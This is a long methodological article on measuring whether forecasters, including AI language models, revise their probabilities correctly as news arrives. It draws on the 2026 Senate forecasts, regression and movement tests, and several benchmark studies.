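The full range of Senate forecasts was wider still, from even odds in The Economist's final forecast to about 76% on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi.

One reason for the disagreement is that polling averages include different surveys. In late October, Silver Bulletin's average had the Democrat ahead by 1.1 points in Kansas, while RealClearPolling's had the Republican ahead by 0.3. Forecasters also add different information about incumbents, candidates and the economy.

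How a forecaster treats shared error matters even more for a question about a whole chamber. Suppose a party has a 75% chance in each of four races and needs to win all four. If the races are independent, its chance is 32%. If one national polling error decides all four, its chance is 75%. *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026) explained that Democrats led in seven Republican-held seats, but that a polling error like the one in 2020 or 2024 would have left them with 50 seats, one short of a majority. Two forecasters could agree on the lead in every state and still differ about the Senate because they expected shared errors of different sizes. Just before the election, *How Confident Can Election Forecasters Be About Who Controls the Senate?* (Stanley, 2026) reported on a study that found Senate forecasts less certain than they look,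 because national forces increasingly decide the races.

The forecasters' revisions differed too. From October 3 to the end of the campaign, log odds rose by 0.59 at Silver Bulletin, 0.46 at Decision Desk HQ and 0.38 at FiftyPlusOne. Over the last ten days or so, though, log odds rose by almost the same amount, between 0.31 and 0.35, at the three forecasters with figures for both dates. So forecasters can disagree strongly about a probability but agree about how much it should change. The similarity may be partly luck, and some of the rise probably came from election day getting closer, not from new polls.

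Human crowds and markets can differ even more. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that in the final week, superforecasters raised the Democrat's chance in Kansas from 52% to 55%, while Polymarket rose from 38% to 53%. The market moved five times as far in log odds, but most of that move only brought it to the 52% at which the superforecasters had started the week.

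There is therefore no single correct update to compare a model's with. The researcher can calculate how far a poll should move the forecast under several plausible sizes of error, and call the model's shift an overreaction only if it is larger than all of the calculated shifts.

### What the polls add, and how they missed

Most published forecasts combine polls with other information. *ElectIt*, by Ebanks, Katz and King, instead gives three forecasts of the 2026 elections. The first uses no polls, only information such as past results, incumbency and the tendency of the president's party to lose seats in midterms. The second gives more weight to simulated elections that agree with national polls on which party people want in the House. The third also moves the simulated races towards their state and district polls, and shifts the national trend by part of the gap between polls and simulations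 that is common across races.

Subtracting the log odds of the first forecast from those of the third gives the combined strength of all the polls. For example, if a party's chance were 55% without polls and 75% with them, the polls would have a strength of 0.90, or a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. Users can also change the assumed polling error and drift on ElectIt's website to see how much the answer depends on each.

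A researcher can do the same with an AI forecaster by running it with and without access to polls. *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms* (Wheeler, 2026) describes an informal version, run two weeks before the election. When told to read polls, betting markets and Wheeler's own model, all ten chatbots predicted a Democratic Senate. Without these sources, six predicted a Republican one. The result does not show how much weight the chatbots put on polls, because Wheeler changed several sources at once and asked only for a winner. A chatbot could switch sides by moving from 49% to 51%.

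Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points on average across the races counted by then, and did so in 18 of 22 Senate races. The polls were off by about 9 points in Texas and North Carolina. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five pollsters across six close Senate races. Their average errors ranged from 2.1 to 7.15 points, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats.

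Independent errors would not have fallen so consistently on one side. Morris mostly blames pollsters' models of who was likely to vote, especially those that relied heavily on whether people had voted before. Rothschild says pollsters' corrections for having underestimated Donald Trump may have helped cause the new miss, but notes that some pollsters came very close to the result.

If the shared error had been equally large in the other direction, Republicans could have kept the Senate with the same polls. So the result doesn't show that Silver Bulletin's 81.5% was right and The Economist's roughly even odds were wrong.

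### Language models asked about the same election every day

Cen and colleagues put election questions to about a dozen language models almost every day during the 2024 US campaign and published the answers. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses the models' predictions from this dataset of what share of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It compares these predictions with five polls from July to October.

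All nine model versions that gave usable answers about Harris overestimated her favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. For Trump, the errors were mostly 5 to 10 points, with predictions too low compared with Quinnipiac and Gallup and too high compared with the other three polls.

Several models came in versions with and without internet access. Internet access made the answers change more often but did not consistently bring them closer to the polls. Some models hardly reacted to anything. GPT-4o gave the same answer about Trump throughout the study, while a version of Claude Sonnet with internet access changed its answer almost daily. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models' training text was unrepresentative and contained much less about Harris as a presidential candidate than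 about Trump. These models are now about two years old, and the researchers asked them simple questions without trying to get the best possible forecast.

A model's estimates can be biased even if it updates them correctly. Suppose polls put Harris's favourability at 46% one week and 48% the next, and a model's estimates are 61% and then 63%. Both estimates are 15 points too high, but the two-point revision is exactly right. Even GPT-4o's constant answer about Trump could be reasonable if opinion of Trump hardly changed.

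The comparison with five polls can't settle this because the polls came from different organisations and surveyed different groups, some all adults and others only registered or likely voters. A change from one poll to the next could reflect a difference between pollsters rather than a change in opinion. To test updating, a researcher could compare changes in a model's daily answers with changes in successive polls by one firm. In addition, favourability is a percentage of voters, not the probability of an event, so the answers do not form a probability path.

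The closest thing to a daily AI forecast of the 2026 midterms has a similar limitation. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* describes a project that put voters' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok every day and had collected about 275,000 answers by November 1. A typical question named an issue the voter cared about and asked which candidate's record and positions fitted best. In seven of eight races with polls, the margin between the candidates was over two points wider in the chatbots' choices than in the polls. In Ohio, for example, the Democrat led by 4.6 points in the polls and by 23 in the chatbots' choices.

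The chatbots were choosing candidates, not estimating the vote or the chance of winning, so the gap in Ohio doesn't mean that they overreacted to the polls. In Alaska's race for governor, they chose the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins in about 49% of their answers. Polls gave him 48% of the vote, and betting markets gave him an 87.5% chance of winning. The chatbots' 49% is close to the polls' 48%, but only the markets' 87.5% is a probability that Bayes' rule could update when the next poll arrives.

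## Comparing the model's shifts with the strength of the news

A researcher can compare a log of the model's probabilities with a separate record of the news to test whether the model shifted as much as it should have. The usual method is a regression, which fits a straight line to the model's shifts and the ratings of the news behind them.

### The event regression

For each news item, the researcher takes the model's last forecast before the news and its first usable forecast afterward, converts both to log odds, and subtracts the first from the second. The line is

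shift in log odds = a + s × evidence strength + error

This test takes the expected update from an outside rating, whereas Imran and colleagues fitted the same kind of line using the model's own likelihoods. A Bayesian's line has a slope s of 1 and an intercept a of 0. If the ratings are accurate, a slope above 1 means overreaction and a slope below 1 means underreaction.

The record for the bill had four items, with strengths of 0.92, 0, 0.18 and −0.69. Suppose the model's forecast went from 40% to 58% after the leak, 60% after the two repeats, 62% after the committee published its schedule, and 50% after the rebellion. Its shifts in log odds were 0.73, 0.08, 0.08 and −0.49. The fitted line has a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of 0.03. The model finished at 50%, as a Bayesian would have, only because its overall rise and its later fall were too small by about the same amount.

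The correlation between shifts and strengths in this example is 0.99, because a correlation ignores the size of the updates. The two measures are related by

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of shifts / standard deviation of strengths)

The intercept is the average shift after news of zero strength. An intercept of 0.2 would take a forecast from 50% to 55% after an irrelevant article. The model may be treating any coverage as evidence that the event will happen, or the researcher may have forgotten to subtract the change expected as a deadline approaches. A model whose forecasts rise after some irrelevant articles and fall after others can have an intercept of zero, so the points' distance from the line matters too. Noise in the model's output adds to that distance but does not change the slope on average.

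Fitting a single line to all the news can miss opposite errors on weak and strong signals. Augenblick and colleagues' curve for people implies a weight of 1.29 on a 55% signal and 0.73 on a 90% signal. In a test with equal numbers of both, the slope would be 0.73 because strong signals have far more influence on the fit, and it would not show the overreaction to weak signals. It therefore makes sense to fit weak and strong news separately, and good and bad news separately.

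The model's starting point can also affect its shift. *Fooling Yourself* gave the earlier log odds and the new signal separate weights. In all three versions of the experiment, people put too much weight on the signal and too little on their earlier log odds, so they overreacted to evidence and also drifted back towards 50%. A regression without a separate weight for the earlier log odds could mix up these two errors. However, noise in the earlier forecast also makes its weight look too small.

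### Late reactions and early ones

A model may take a day or two to react, particularly if it carries its forecasts forward. To detect this, the researcher can relate each day's shift to the news of neighbouring days:

shift on day t = a + s₋₁ × strength(t + 1) + s₀ × strength(t) + s₁ × strength(t − 1) + s₂ × strength(t − 2) + error

Here s₀ is the reaction on the day the news becomes usable, s₁ and s₂ are reactions one and two days later, and s₋₁ is movement on the day before. These invented examples show how different forecasters would look:

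| Forecaster | Day before | Same day | Next day | Two days later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow but complete | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Underreacting | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Overreacting, then correcting | 0 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Moving early | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who measured only the same-day reaction would record 0.6 for three of these forecasters and miss the differences between them.

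Betting markets can be slow in this way. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) compares prices on the exchange Kalshi during 1,438 basketball games with a win probability calculated each minute from the pre-game price and the state of play. When the calculated probability moved by 1 point, the price moved by only about 0.64 points in the same minute. This shortfall predicted further price changes over the next several minutes, even after the researchers subtracted later changes in the calculated probability. The same subtraction matters when testing AI forecasters, because a forecast that rises on Wednesday may be responding to Wednesday's news rather than reacting late to Tuesday's.

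If a model's forecast shifts before the news is published, that suggests later information has leaked to it. In a replay, the leak most likely comes from the search engine. *ForecastGym* (2026) repeated searches after questions had been settled and found that, despite date filters, the results nearly stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. Its benchmark avoids this by saving search results every two days while questions are open and later giving models only those saved results.

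But an early move can also be legitimate. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) examined 4.57 million articles about US companies, grouped them into stories, and used neutral news as a placebo. Share prices moved mostly on or before the day of publication. By the close of that day, the average move in the direction of the news was 2.8 times as large as the move that remained twenty days later. When a rumour came first, prices moved mostly around the rumour and little more when the news followed.

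A forecaster that has anticipated the news may hardly react when it is published. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) looked at Chicago markets before and after official forecast updates. When an update changed the forecast by 1°F, the market moved by 0.011°F in the 45 minutes before and 0.007°F afterward. On average, the official forecast moved about four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards the forecast.

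To separate leakage from anticipation, the researcher can examine the early window only for events that nobody could have foreseen, such as an assassination attempt. If the forecast still moves the day before such an event, either later information has reached the model or the event's recorded time is wrong.

### When one story moves many questions

A national poll can change forecasts for the Senate races in Ohio, Texas and Kansas on the same morning. If the researcher has overrated the poll's strength as evidence, all three shifts will look too small. Treating them as three independent pieces of evidence makes the estimated slope seem more precise than it is.

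*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) has 484 observations of market expectations about inflation, but they come from only 79 groups of data releases, or about six observations per group. If the errors within a group have a correlation of r, and the m observations in it share the same rating, then

effective number of observations = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With r at 0.5, the 484 observations carry about as much information as 136 independent ones, and the true standard error is almost twice what a standard regression would give.

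The remedy is to use standard errors that allow for correlation within each event, or to resample whole events instead of individual forecasts. The same remedy applies when one question receives many news items. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), which uses AI models' readings of company news, allows for correlation within dates and within firms.

Testing more models on the same questions cannot replace testing more questions. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, tested seven models on 40 questions and found that differences between questions explained 85% of the variation in final Brier scores, while differences between models explained 0.5%.

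### Errors in the ratings flatten the slope

Random errors in the ratings make a forecaster look less responsive than it is. The items with the highest ratings include many that the rater overrated, so a good forecaster moves less on them than the ratings imply. If the errors are unrelated to the true strengths and to the model's shifts,

expected slope = true slope × variance of true strengths / (variance of true strengths + variance of errors)

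If half the variance of the ratings is error, a perfect Bayesian has an expected slope of 0.5. A forecaster that reacts twice as strongly as it should has an expected slope of 1, so it looks like a perfect Bayesian.

Averaging several raters' scores reduces the problem but does not remove it. If each rater's errors have the same variance as the true strengths, a Bayesian would still have a slope of 0.83 when the scores of five independent raters are averaged.

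A better remedy is to use one independent rating as an instrument for another. This keeps only the variation on which the two ratings agree:

corrected slope = covariance(shift, second rating) / covariance(first rating, second rating)

Suppose the true strengths and each rater's errors all have a variance of 0.5. A Bayesian's shifts then have a covariance of 0.5 with either rating. The ordinary regression divides this covariance by the variance of the first rating, which is 1, and gives a slope of 0.5. The corrected regression divides it by the covariance between the two ratings, which is 0.5 because the raters' independent errors don't contribute to it, and gives the correct slope of 1.

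The correction fails if the raters make the same mistakes. If they share half their error variance, the covariance between the ratings rises to 0.75 and the Bayesian's slope is 0.67. Two language models trained on similar text may well share errors, so a human rating is probably a better instrument for a model's rating than a second model's rating.

The correction also doesn't help if the first rating exaggerates every strength. If it doubles them all, the corrected slope for a Bayesian is 0.5. This is a concern with language models as raters, since Murphy found that even the better method of rating evidence needed heavy scaling down. One way to set the scale is to include polls among the rated items and compare their ratings with the strengths calculated from past polling errors.

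Comparisons between models are more robust. If every model sees the same news, and the raters' errors are unrelated to any model's shifts, rating error flattens all the slopes by the same proportion. A researcher who finds slopes of 0.4 and 0.6 can't conclude that either model underreacts, but can conclude that the second reacts about 1.5 times as strongly as the first.

### Evidence assembled with the outcome in mind

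Forecasting models can look more responsive than they are if the language model writing their briefings has access to the outcome. Jenkins and Cardei tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on each question, first with no briefing and then with three increasingly detailed ones. The language model that wrote the briefings had access to the outcome in only one of two versions, where it was instructed not to state it.

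Much of the apparent responsiveness depended on who had assembled the evidence. The average probability on the eventual answer rose from 52% to 69% with the writer that knew the outcome, but only to 57% with the writer that didn't. A check of the first writer's briefings had found explicit giveaways in only 1.67% of cases, so reading them for leaks would not have revealed the problem. The second writer may have produced weaker evidence, and the experiment can't fully separate this explanation from biased selection by the first.

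Jenkins and Cardei also show why such tests should use log odds. They measured the average rise in probability per level of briefing, and proved that this slope cannot exceed 0.4 × (1 − starting probability) for a forecast that never moves away from the truth. A model that starts with 50% on the right answer can have a slope of at most 0.20, and one that starts with 90% at most 0.04, however well it uses the evidence. A slope measured in log odds has no such limit. The briefings were also numbered by level instead of rated for strength, so there was no correct slope to compare the models with.

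### A human crowd in place of the ratings

Many tests compare the model's shift with the shift in a crowd's forecast or a market price instead of with ratings. This takes less work, and a crowd that has read the news carefully may judge it better than five raters would. But the crowd's errors then affect the result, and random changes in its average flatten the slope just as rating errors do.

A slow crowd has the opposite effect. If a market moves only 0.64 times as far as it should, and has no noise, a perfect Bayesian will have a slope of 1/0.64, or 1.56, and seem to overreact. Human forecasters can also move too much, so the bias can go in either direction.

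A human crowd was a natural standard when models forecast much worse than people. It is a weaker standard now that Forecasting Research finds the best AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If a leading system and a crowd react differently to news such as a resignation, the difference alone is no longer much reason to think the system is wrong.

### EvolveCast

The best-known test of this kind is EvolveCast, by Yuan and colleagues. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had at least 100 individual forecasts and were first posted after October 2023. They treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something might have happened. After discarding very short comments and those from bots, they searched Google for articles from the preceding week using the question's text, and kept the article most similar in meaning to the comment. This produced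 1,613 question–news pairs from 203 questions. In a manual check of 20 pairs, 90% of the articles were relevant and newer than the question. With so few checked, the true share could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%.

Yuan and colleagues tested three small DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the three models of the same sizes they were based on. Each model gave a score from 1 to 10 without news, as of the question's opening date. In a separate prompt dated to the article's publication, it gave another score after seeing the headline. The researchers then recorded whether the model and the crowd had each moved up, down or not at all.

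The models' stated scores agreed with the crowd's direction in 22% to 35% of cases. Picking one of the three labels at random would agree a third of the time, and four of the six models did worse. When the researchers instead asked whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, agreement reached 49% for the best model. These models could evidently judge the direction of the news better than their pairs of scores suggested.

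Showing the models all the headlines since the question opened, instead of only the latest, did not improve agreement. It fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion-parameter one, and barely changed for the smallest model. The larger models predicted a rise more often when the crowd had not moved.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models updated too conservatively, but the results support this less well than they support the finding of poor agreement. The main measure of size was the average squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's. Its square root was about 15 or 16 percentage points, but a model that moves 15 points too far gets the same result as one that moves 15 points too little. Jhang (2026) similarly objects in *Hearsay or Fact?* that EvolveCast's main text never directly compares how far the models and the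 people moved.

The evidence on direction is mixed too. When asked for a direction, the larger models chose "still" too often, as a conservative forecaster would. But all three reasoning models, when giving scores, had trouble staying still when the crowd did, which looks more like noise or overreaction.

The test's design could have made the models appear to underreact when they did not. The crowd could read full articles, the comments and anything else available, while the models saw only headlines. The crowd's change also seems to be measured from the question's opening to the article's date. If so, it includes the effect of all the news in between, while a model in the main test saw only the latest headline. The accumulated-news test removes part of this mismatch, but the models did worse on it, which suggests that missing news was not their only problem.

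The ten-step scale is also too coarse for small revisions. EvolveCast counted any change in the crowd's figure as a movement. If the crowd rose from 52% to 55%, a model that answered 5 both times would be marked wrong, while one that moved from 5 to 6 at random would be marked correct.

The researchers also transformed the crowd's probabilities. If P is the crowd's probability, the figure they used was

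h = σ(ln(P / 0.5) / ln 2), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This leaves 50% unchanged but turns 80% into 66% and 100% into 73%. Yuan and colleagues say they rescaled the models' scores to run from 0 to 1, but mention no similar transformation. If they applied none, a rise from 50% to 80% would count as 16 points for the crowd but 30 for a model. The mismatch would make the models look too reactive to good news, so it can't explain a finding of underreaction, but it makes the sizes of the reported differences hard to interpret.

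The description also defines P as the crowd's probability of the correct outcome, while the models scored the chance that the event would happen. Taken literally, this definition would reverse the direction of the crowd's shifts on every question that resolved as no. The wording may just be loose, but if the researchers did not reverse the models' scores to match, the mismatch could help explain agreement below one third.

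EvolveCast shows that six small models tracked the crowd poorly when they gave numerical forecasts, but it does not establish that they underreacted to the news. These models are also far weaker than the AI forecasters that now match people.

### Caution and the use of sources in Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues tested stronger models in Prophet Arena, the benchmark that gives every model the same sources. The full evaluation covered 23 models and 1,367 Kalshi events. To examine more closely how the models used their sources, the researchers chose 100 of these events at random.

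On markets that resolved as yes, most models gave lower probabilities than the market did. Yang and colleagues call this conservatism and link it to the added sources. Llama 4 Scout rarely went as high as the market price, even when that price was close to 100%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market.

The comparison cannot show that the models reacted too weakly to news, because it uses a single forecast and a single market price, with no forecast from before the news. Because it covers only markets that resolved as yes, it cannot distinguish a cautious model from one that leans towards "no" on every question. A cautious model would also give higher probabilities than the market on events that did not happen.

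A model that is more cautious than a market isn't necessarily wrong. In the full evaluation, GPT-5's average calibration gap was 0.042, against 0.069 for the market. But departing from a displayed market price has usually not made forecasts more accurate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench by August 11 had reliably beaten the market prices they received, and 442 had scored worse.

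The models in Prophet Arena also saw the market price, so forecasts close to that price are weak evidence of how the models read the sources. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an extreme case from ForecastBench, where GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Yang and colleagues compared forecasts made with sources, prices, both, or neither. Models did best with both, but only slightly worse with prices alone. Adding sources mainly made forecast quality more consistent. Sources seemed to help more in politics than in sports or entertainment, and in some cases they made forecasts worse. For a test of updating, the useful comparison is between forecasts made with sources only and those made with neither.

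Several leading models were more accurate than the market long before an event, but the market overtook them as resolution approached. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the market's faster use of breaking news. All the models relied on the same search agent, so the delay may have come from the search rather than from how the models weighed what they read.

### What happens when researchers add news

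In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, a study from a workshop at the AI conference AAAI 2026, Karkar and Chopra (2025) gave four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) 150 questions with and without news. The news was up to ten snippets published before each question's creation date, and the researchers removed any later articles that got past the date filter.

The effect depended on both subject and model. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment fell from 68% to 40%. Each subject had only 25 questions, so each change amounts to seven answers. Averaged over the six subjects, the Brier score improved from 0.228 to 0.212 for GPT-5 and from 0.385 to 0.357 for GPT-4.1, and got slightly worse for the other two models.

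Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news made models' forecasts worse. In one case, a model changed its answer from no to yes on whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13 after reading about record highs and optimistic analysts. In another, a model read headlines saying that tariffs on China were likely to rise and predicted that they would exceed 150% by the end of June. If the model's stated confidence of 0.85 in "no" meant a 15% chance of yes, its move to 65% was justified only if the headlines were more than ten times as likely to appear when tariffs were going to exceed 150% as when they were not, which is rarely true of speculative headlines.

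In the remaining case, the question was whether applications to MATS would open in March. The model first took MATS to be an academic programme, but after reading the search results it took it to be the Mid-America Trucking Show. A regression would record this as a large reaction to irrelevant news, although the model had started answering a different question.

Because Karkar and Chopra identified these failures partly from the outcomes, the examples can't show how common overreaction is. A rumour may justify a higher forecast even if it turns out to be false. The study also compares forecasts made without news to forecasts made with ten snippets at once, so it can't show which event caused a shift.

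### Frontier models in 2026

No published study appears to have run the full event regression on the frontier models of late 2026, but recent work covers parts of it. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 230 events from March to May 2026 for twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The models could search an archive of dated news but never saw market prices. In one version, the models kept notes between forecasts.

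Ye and colleagues estimated how much news had arrived between two dates by counting dated entries in the other models' notes, so that they did not judge a model by its own idea of what counted as news. They measured error with a Brier score summed over all possible answers, which can be as high as 2. For models without notes of their own, this score fell by an average of 0.071 in the quarter of intervals with the most new evidence and 0.007 in the quarter with the least. Models that could not search hardly improved in any interval.

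These models evidently improved their forecasts when news arrived. But the count measures the amount of evidence, not its strength or direction, so it can't show whether the models shifted their forecasts too much or too little.

The market's error score fell by 0.159 from the first third of an event to the last, compared with 0.064 for the models without notes. The models may have underreacted, or market prices may have reflected information missing from the archive. Ye and colleagues also favoured forecast dates on which the market had moved a lot. Some of those moves were probably noise, and a forecaster that rightly ignored them would seem to underreact.

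Jhang's experiment controlled the direction of the evidence instead. It used short everyday scenarios, such as wet ground and umbrellas suggesting rain, then added a sentence that made the conclusion more or less likely. A nearby water-splashing festival, for example, makes rain less likely. The average shift was in the right direction for all fifteen model setups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and ranged from 16 to 29 percentage points.

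Adding "Someone said that" to the start of the same sentence reduced the average movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 setups. It is reasonable for models to move somewhat less in response to hearsay, but in several setups the wording also made them move in the wrong direction more often, which less trust in the source doesn't justify.

The scenarios specify the correct direction of each update but not its size, so Jhang makes no claim about overreaction or underreaction. When asked for a single probability, models often answered 0% or 100%, which is a problem for the regression because the log odds are infinite. Asking for five candidate probabilities with weights made such answers less common in every setup, but it also reduced the measured movement in most setups.

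## Testing the probability path without rating the news

To compare a forecaster's shifts with the news, someone must rate how strong each piece of news was, and errors in those ratings can make a perfect Bayesian look slow. Other tests need only the probability path. They rely on the martingale property, which implies that nothing a Bayesian forecaster already knows can predict its average revision.

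The first section described two forecasters that both went from 50% to 80%, one through 60% and 70%, the other through 95% and 20%. They had the same final Brier score, but the second changed its forecast far more to become equally certain. Augenblick and Rabin built a test based on this difference.

### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Movement, the sum of the squared changes along a path, is 0.03 for the first forecaster and 1.125 for the second. The uncertainty of a forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Both forecasters' uncertainty fell by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16.

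For a Bayesian, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the forecast goes from p to q. Then

movement − uncertainty reduction = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

At the time of the first forecast, 2p − 1 is a fixed number. Under the martingale property, the average of q equals p, so the product averages zero. The same holds for every later revision, so the sum of these products also averages zero. If the question resolves, its final uncertainty is zero, so the expected movement over the whole path is p₀(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the opening forecast.

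Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two fair coins, tossed one after the other. An observer starts with a 25% probability of two heads.

| Tosses | Path | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four paths are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the opening uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75. If the observer saw both coins at once, the forecast would jump to 100% a quarter of the time, with movement of 9/16. Otherwise it would fall to zero, with movement of 1/16. The average would again be 3/16. The test works without a record of the news because the expected total movement is the same whether information arrives in one announcement or a hundred small reports.

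The formula also shows that excess movement is positive if forecasts above 50% tend to fall and those below 50% tend to rise. An overreacting forecaster produces this pattern because it becomes too confident, and later evidence tends to move its forecasts back towards 50%.

### Running the test on many questions

The researcher calculates excess movement, which is movement minus uncertainty reduction, for each question, then checks whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The result for one question is weak evidence, because even a forecaster that updated perfectly would score above zero on some questions and below zero on others. In the earlier example record for the bill, the correct forecast went from 40% to 63%, then 67%, then 50%. Whether the bill then passed or failed, the last step would add 0.25, bringing total movement to 0.33 against an opening uncertainty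 of 0.24. The perfect forecaster would therefore have excess movement of 0.09 on this question.

Dividing average movement by average uncertainty reduction gives a ratio that is easier to interpret. A Bayesian's ratio is 1 in a large sample, and a ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement. The ratio doesn't depend on the choice of dates, so a researcher can compare forecasts recorded daily with forecasts recorded weekly.

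The usual significance test can fail if a dataset contains many tiny changes. If the politician in the first section, who wins by avoiding gaffes, had thousands of short periods to get through instead of three weeks, the winning path would have thousands of small rises and hardly any movement, and the test would wrongly reject a perfect Bayesian. Augenblick and Rabin therefore suggest, based on simulations, using the test only if total movement across all paths is at least 3. Resolved questions that open at 50% contribute 0.25 each on average, so reaching 3 would take about 12 of them, compared with about 34 that open at 10% or 153 that open at 2%.

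These are minimums for a valid test, and detecting a moderate error takes more data. In simulations with a forecaster that gave evidence 1.2 times its proper weight, the test detected the problem 10% of the time with 10 paths, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100. As in the event regression, the margin of error must account for questions affected by the same news.

A single path can be suspicious if it swings enough. A Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. A path that goes from 50% to 80% and then swings six times between 80% and 20% would exceed that. A single path has no corresponding lower limit, because of cases like the politician's.

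### What the movement test misses

An error in a revision from exactly 50% has no effect on the statistic, because 2p − 1 is then zero. For example, a forecaster that jumps from 50% to 75% after every article, however irrelevant, adds 0.0625 to both movement and uncertainty reduction. If an AI forecaster starts many questions at 50%, the test will miss any error in its first revision on each of them.

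The test also cannot detect missed news. A forecaster that gives the bill 40% and never looks at it again will pass the test if 40% of such bills succeed. Its path is the one a Bayesian would produce if no information arrived before the vote. Opposite errors can also cancel out, for example if a forecaster overreacts to news soon after a question opens and underreacts near the end.

Excess movement can have several causes. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster that received 20 signals of 75% accuracy before learning the outcome. When the forecaster gave the evidence 1.25 times its proper weight, the ratio was 1.27. When it instead gave its earlier log odds 0.95 times their proper weight, as if it forgot a little at each step, the ratio was 1.14, and a weight of 0.75 produced 2.44. A ratio of 1.2 could therefore come from a clear overreaction to news or from slight forgetting at every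 step. Noise in the recorded probabilities also raises the ratio.

Entrenchment, the tendency to move further in the direction one already leans, has the opposite effect. Giving the earlier log odds 1.25 times their proper weight lowered the ratio to 0.90, and giving the evidence 0.75 times its proper weight lowered it to 0.73.

### People, an algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. After adding each outcome as the last point on the path, they found a ratio of 1.20. Excess movement was a fairly stable personal trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, its correlation between the first and second halves of a year was 0.71. The organisers paid the forecasters for taking part but not for accuracy, which may have made some of them careless.

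This result suggests that individual human forecasters are a poor standard for an AI forecaster. A model with revisions as large as theirs would probably also have too much movement. A crowd's average forecast could have less movement because some individual swings cancel out.

Forecasts from the baseball website Fangraphs, by contrast, moved slightly too little for the amount of uncertainty they resolved, with a ratio of 0.931 over 11,753 games. The site's algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play by looking up how often teams won from similar positions in the past. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the game may have changed since the seasons the algorithm relied on, or that its categories were too coarse. A reference forecast calculated from historical frequencies can therefore fail the test even when no human judgement is involved.

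The results for the betting exchange Betfair depend on the version of the paper. The 2019 version covers 7.4 million transactions from about 286,000 sporting events and reports a ratio of 1.046. Removing very small trades lowered the ratio to 1.012, with individual sports ranging from 0.99 for basketball to 1.16 for American football. An earlier version, summarised in a seminar announcement, USC CESR's *Movement and Uncertainty Resolution in Beliefs*, used 11 million transactions from 150,000 markets. It also traced the overall excess to high-frequency changes, but found that without them prices moved too much early in games and too little towards the end. The 2019 version emphasises that the ratio is close to 1 over whole games and mentions the change from overreaction to underreaction only in passing.

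### Time to resolution as a stand-in for signal strength

Augenblick and colleagues looked again at the early and late parts of games because their card experiment had found overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones. Nobody records the strength of each event in a betting market, so they used the time left in the game as a proxy for it. In basketball, a first-quarter basket is weak evidence about who will win, but one in the last two minutes is often strong evidence.

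They first checked this idea with 500 basketball fans, who estimated a team's chance of winning after each shot. Compared with a calculator based on past games, the fans reacted about 1.6 times as strongly as they should have in the first quarter and less than two-thirds as strongly as they should have in the fourth.

They then divided about 260,000 Betfair events into 24 time windows and compared average movement with average uncertainty reduction in each. In all five sports, movement was too high early on and fell below uncertainty reduction later. They summarised the pattern with a line:

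average movement = a + s × average uncertainty reduction

A Bayesian has a = 0 and s = 1. In every sport, a was above 0 and s was below 1, with s ranging from 0.81 in basketball to 0.95 in ice hockey. The values of a were small, averaging about 0.0018, which is the movement produced when a forecast rises 3 percentage points and then falls back.

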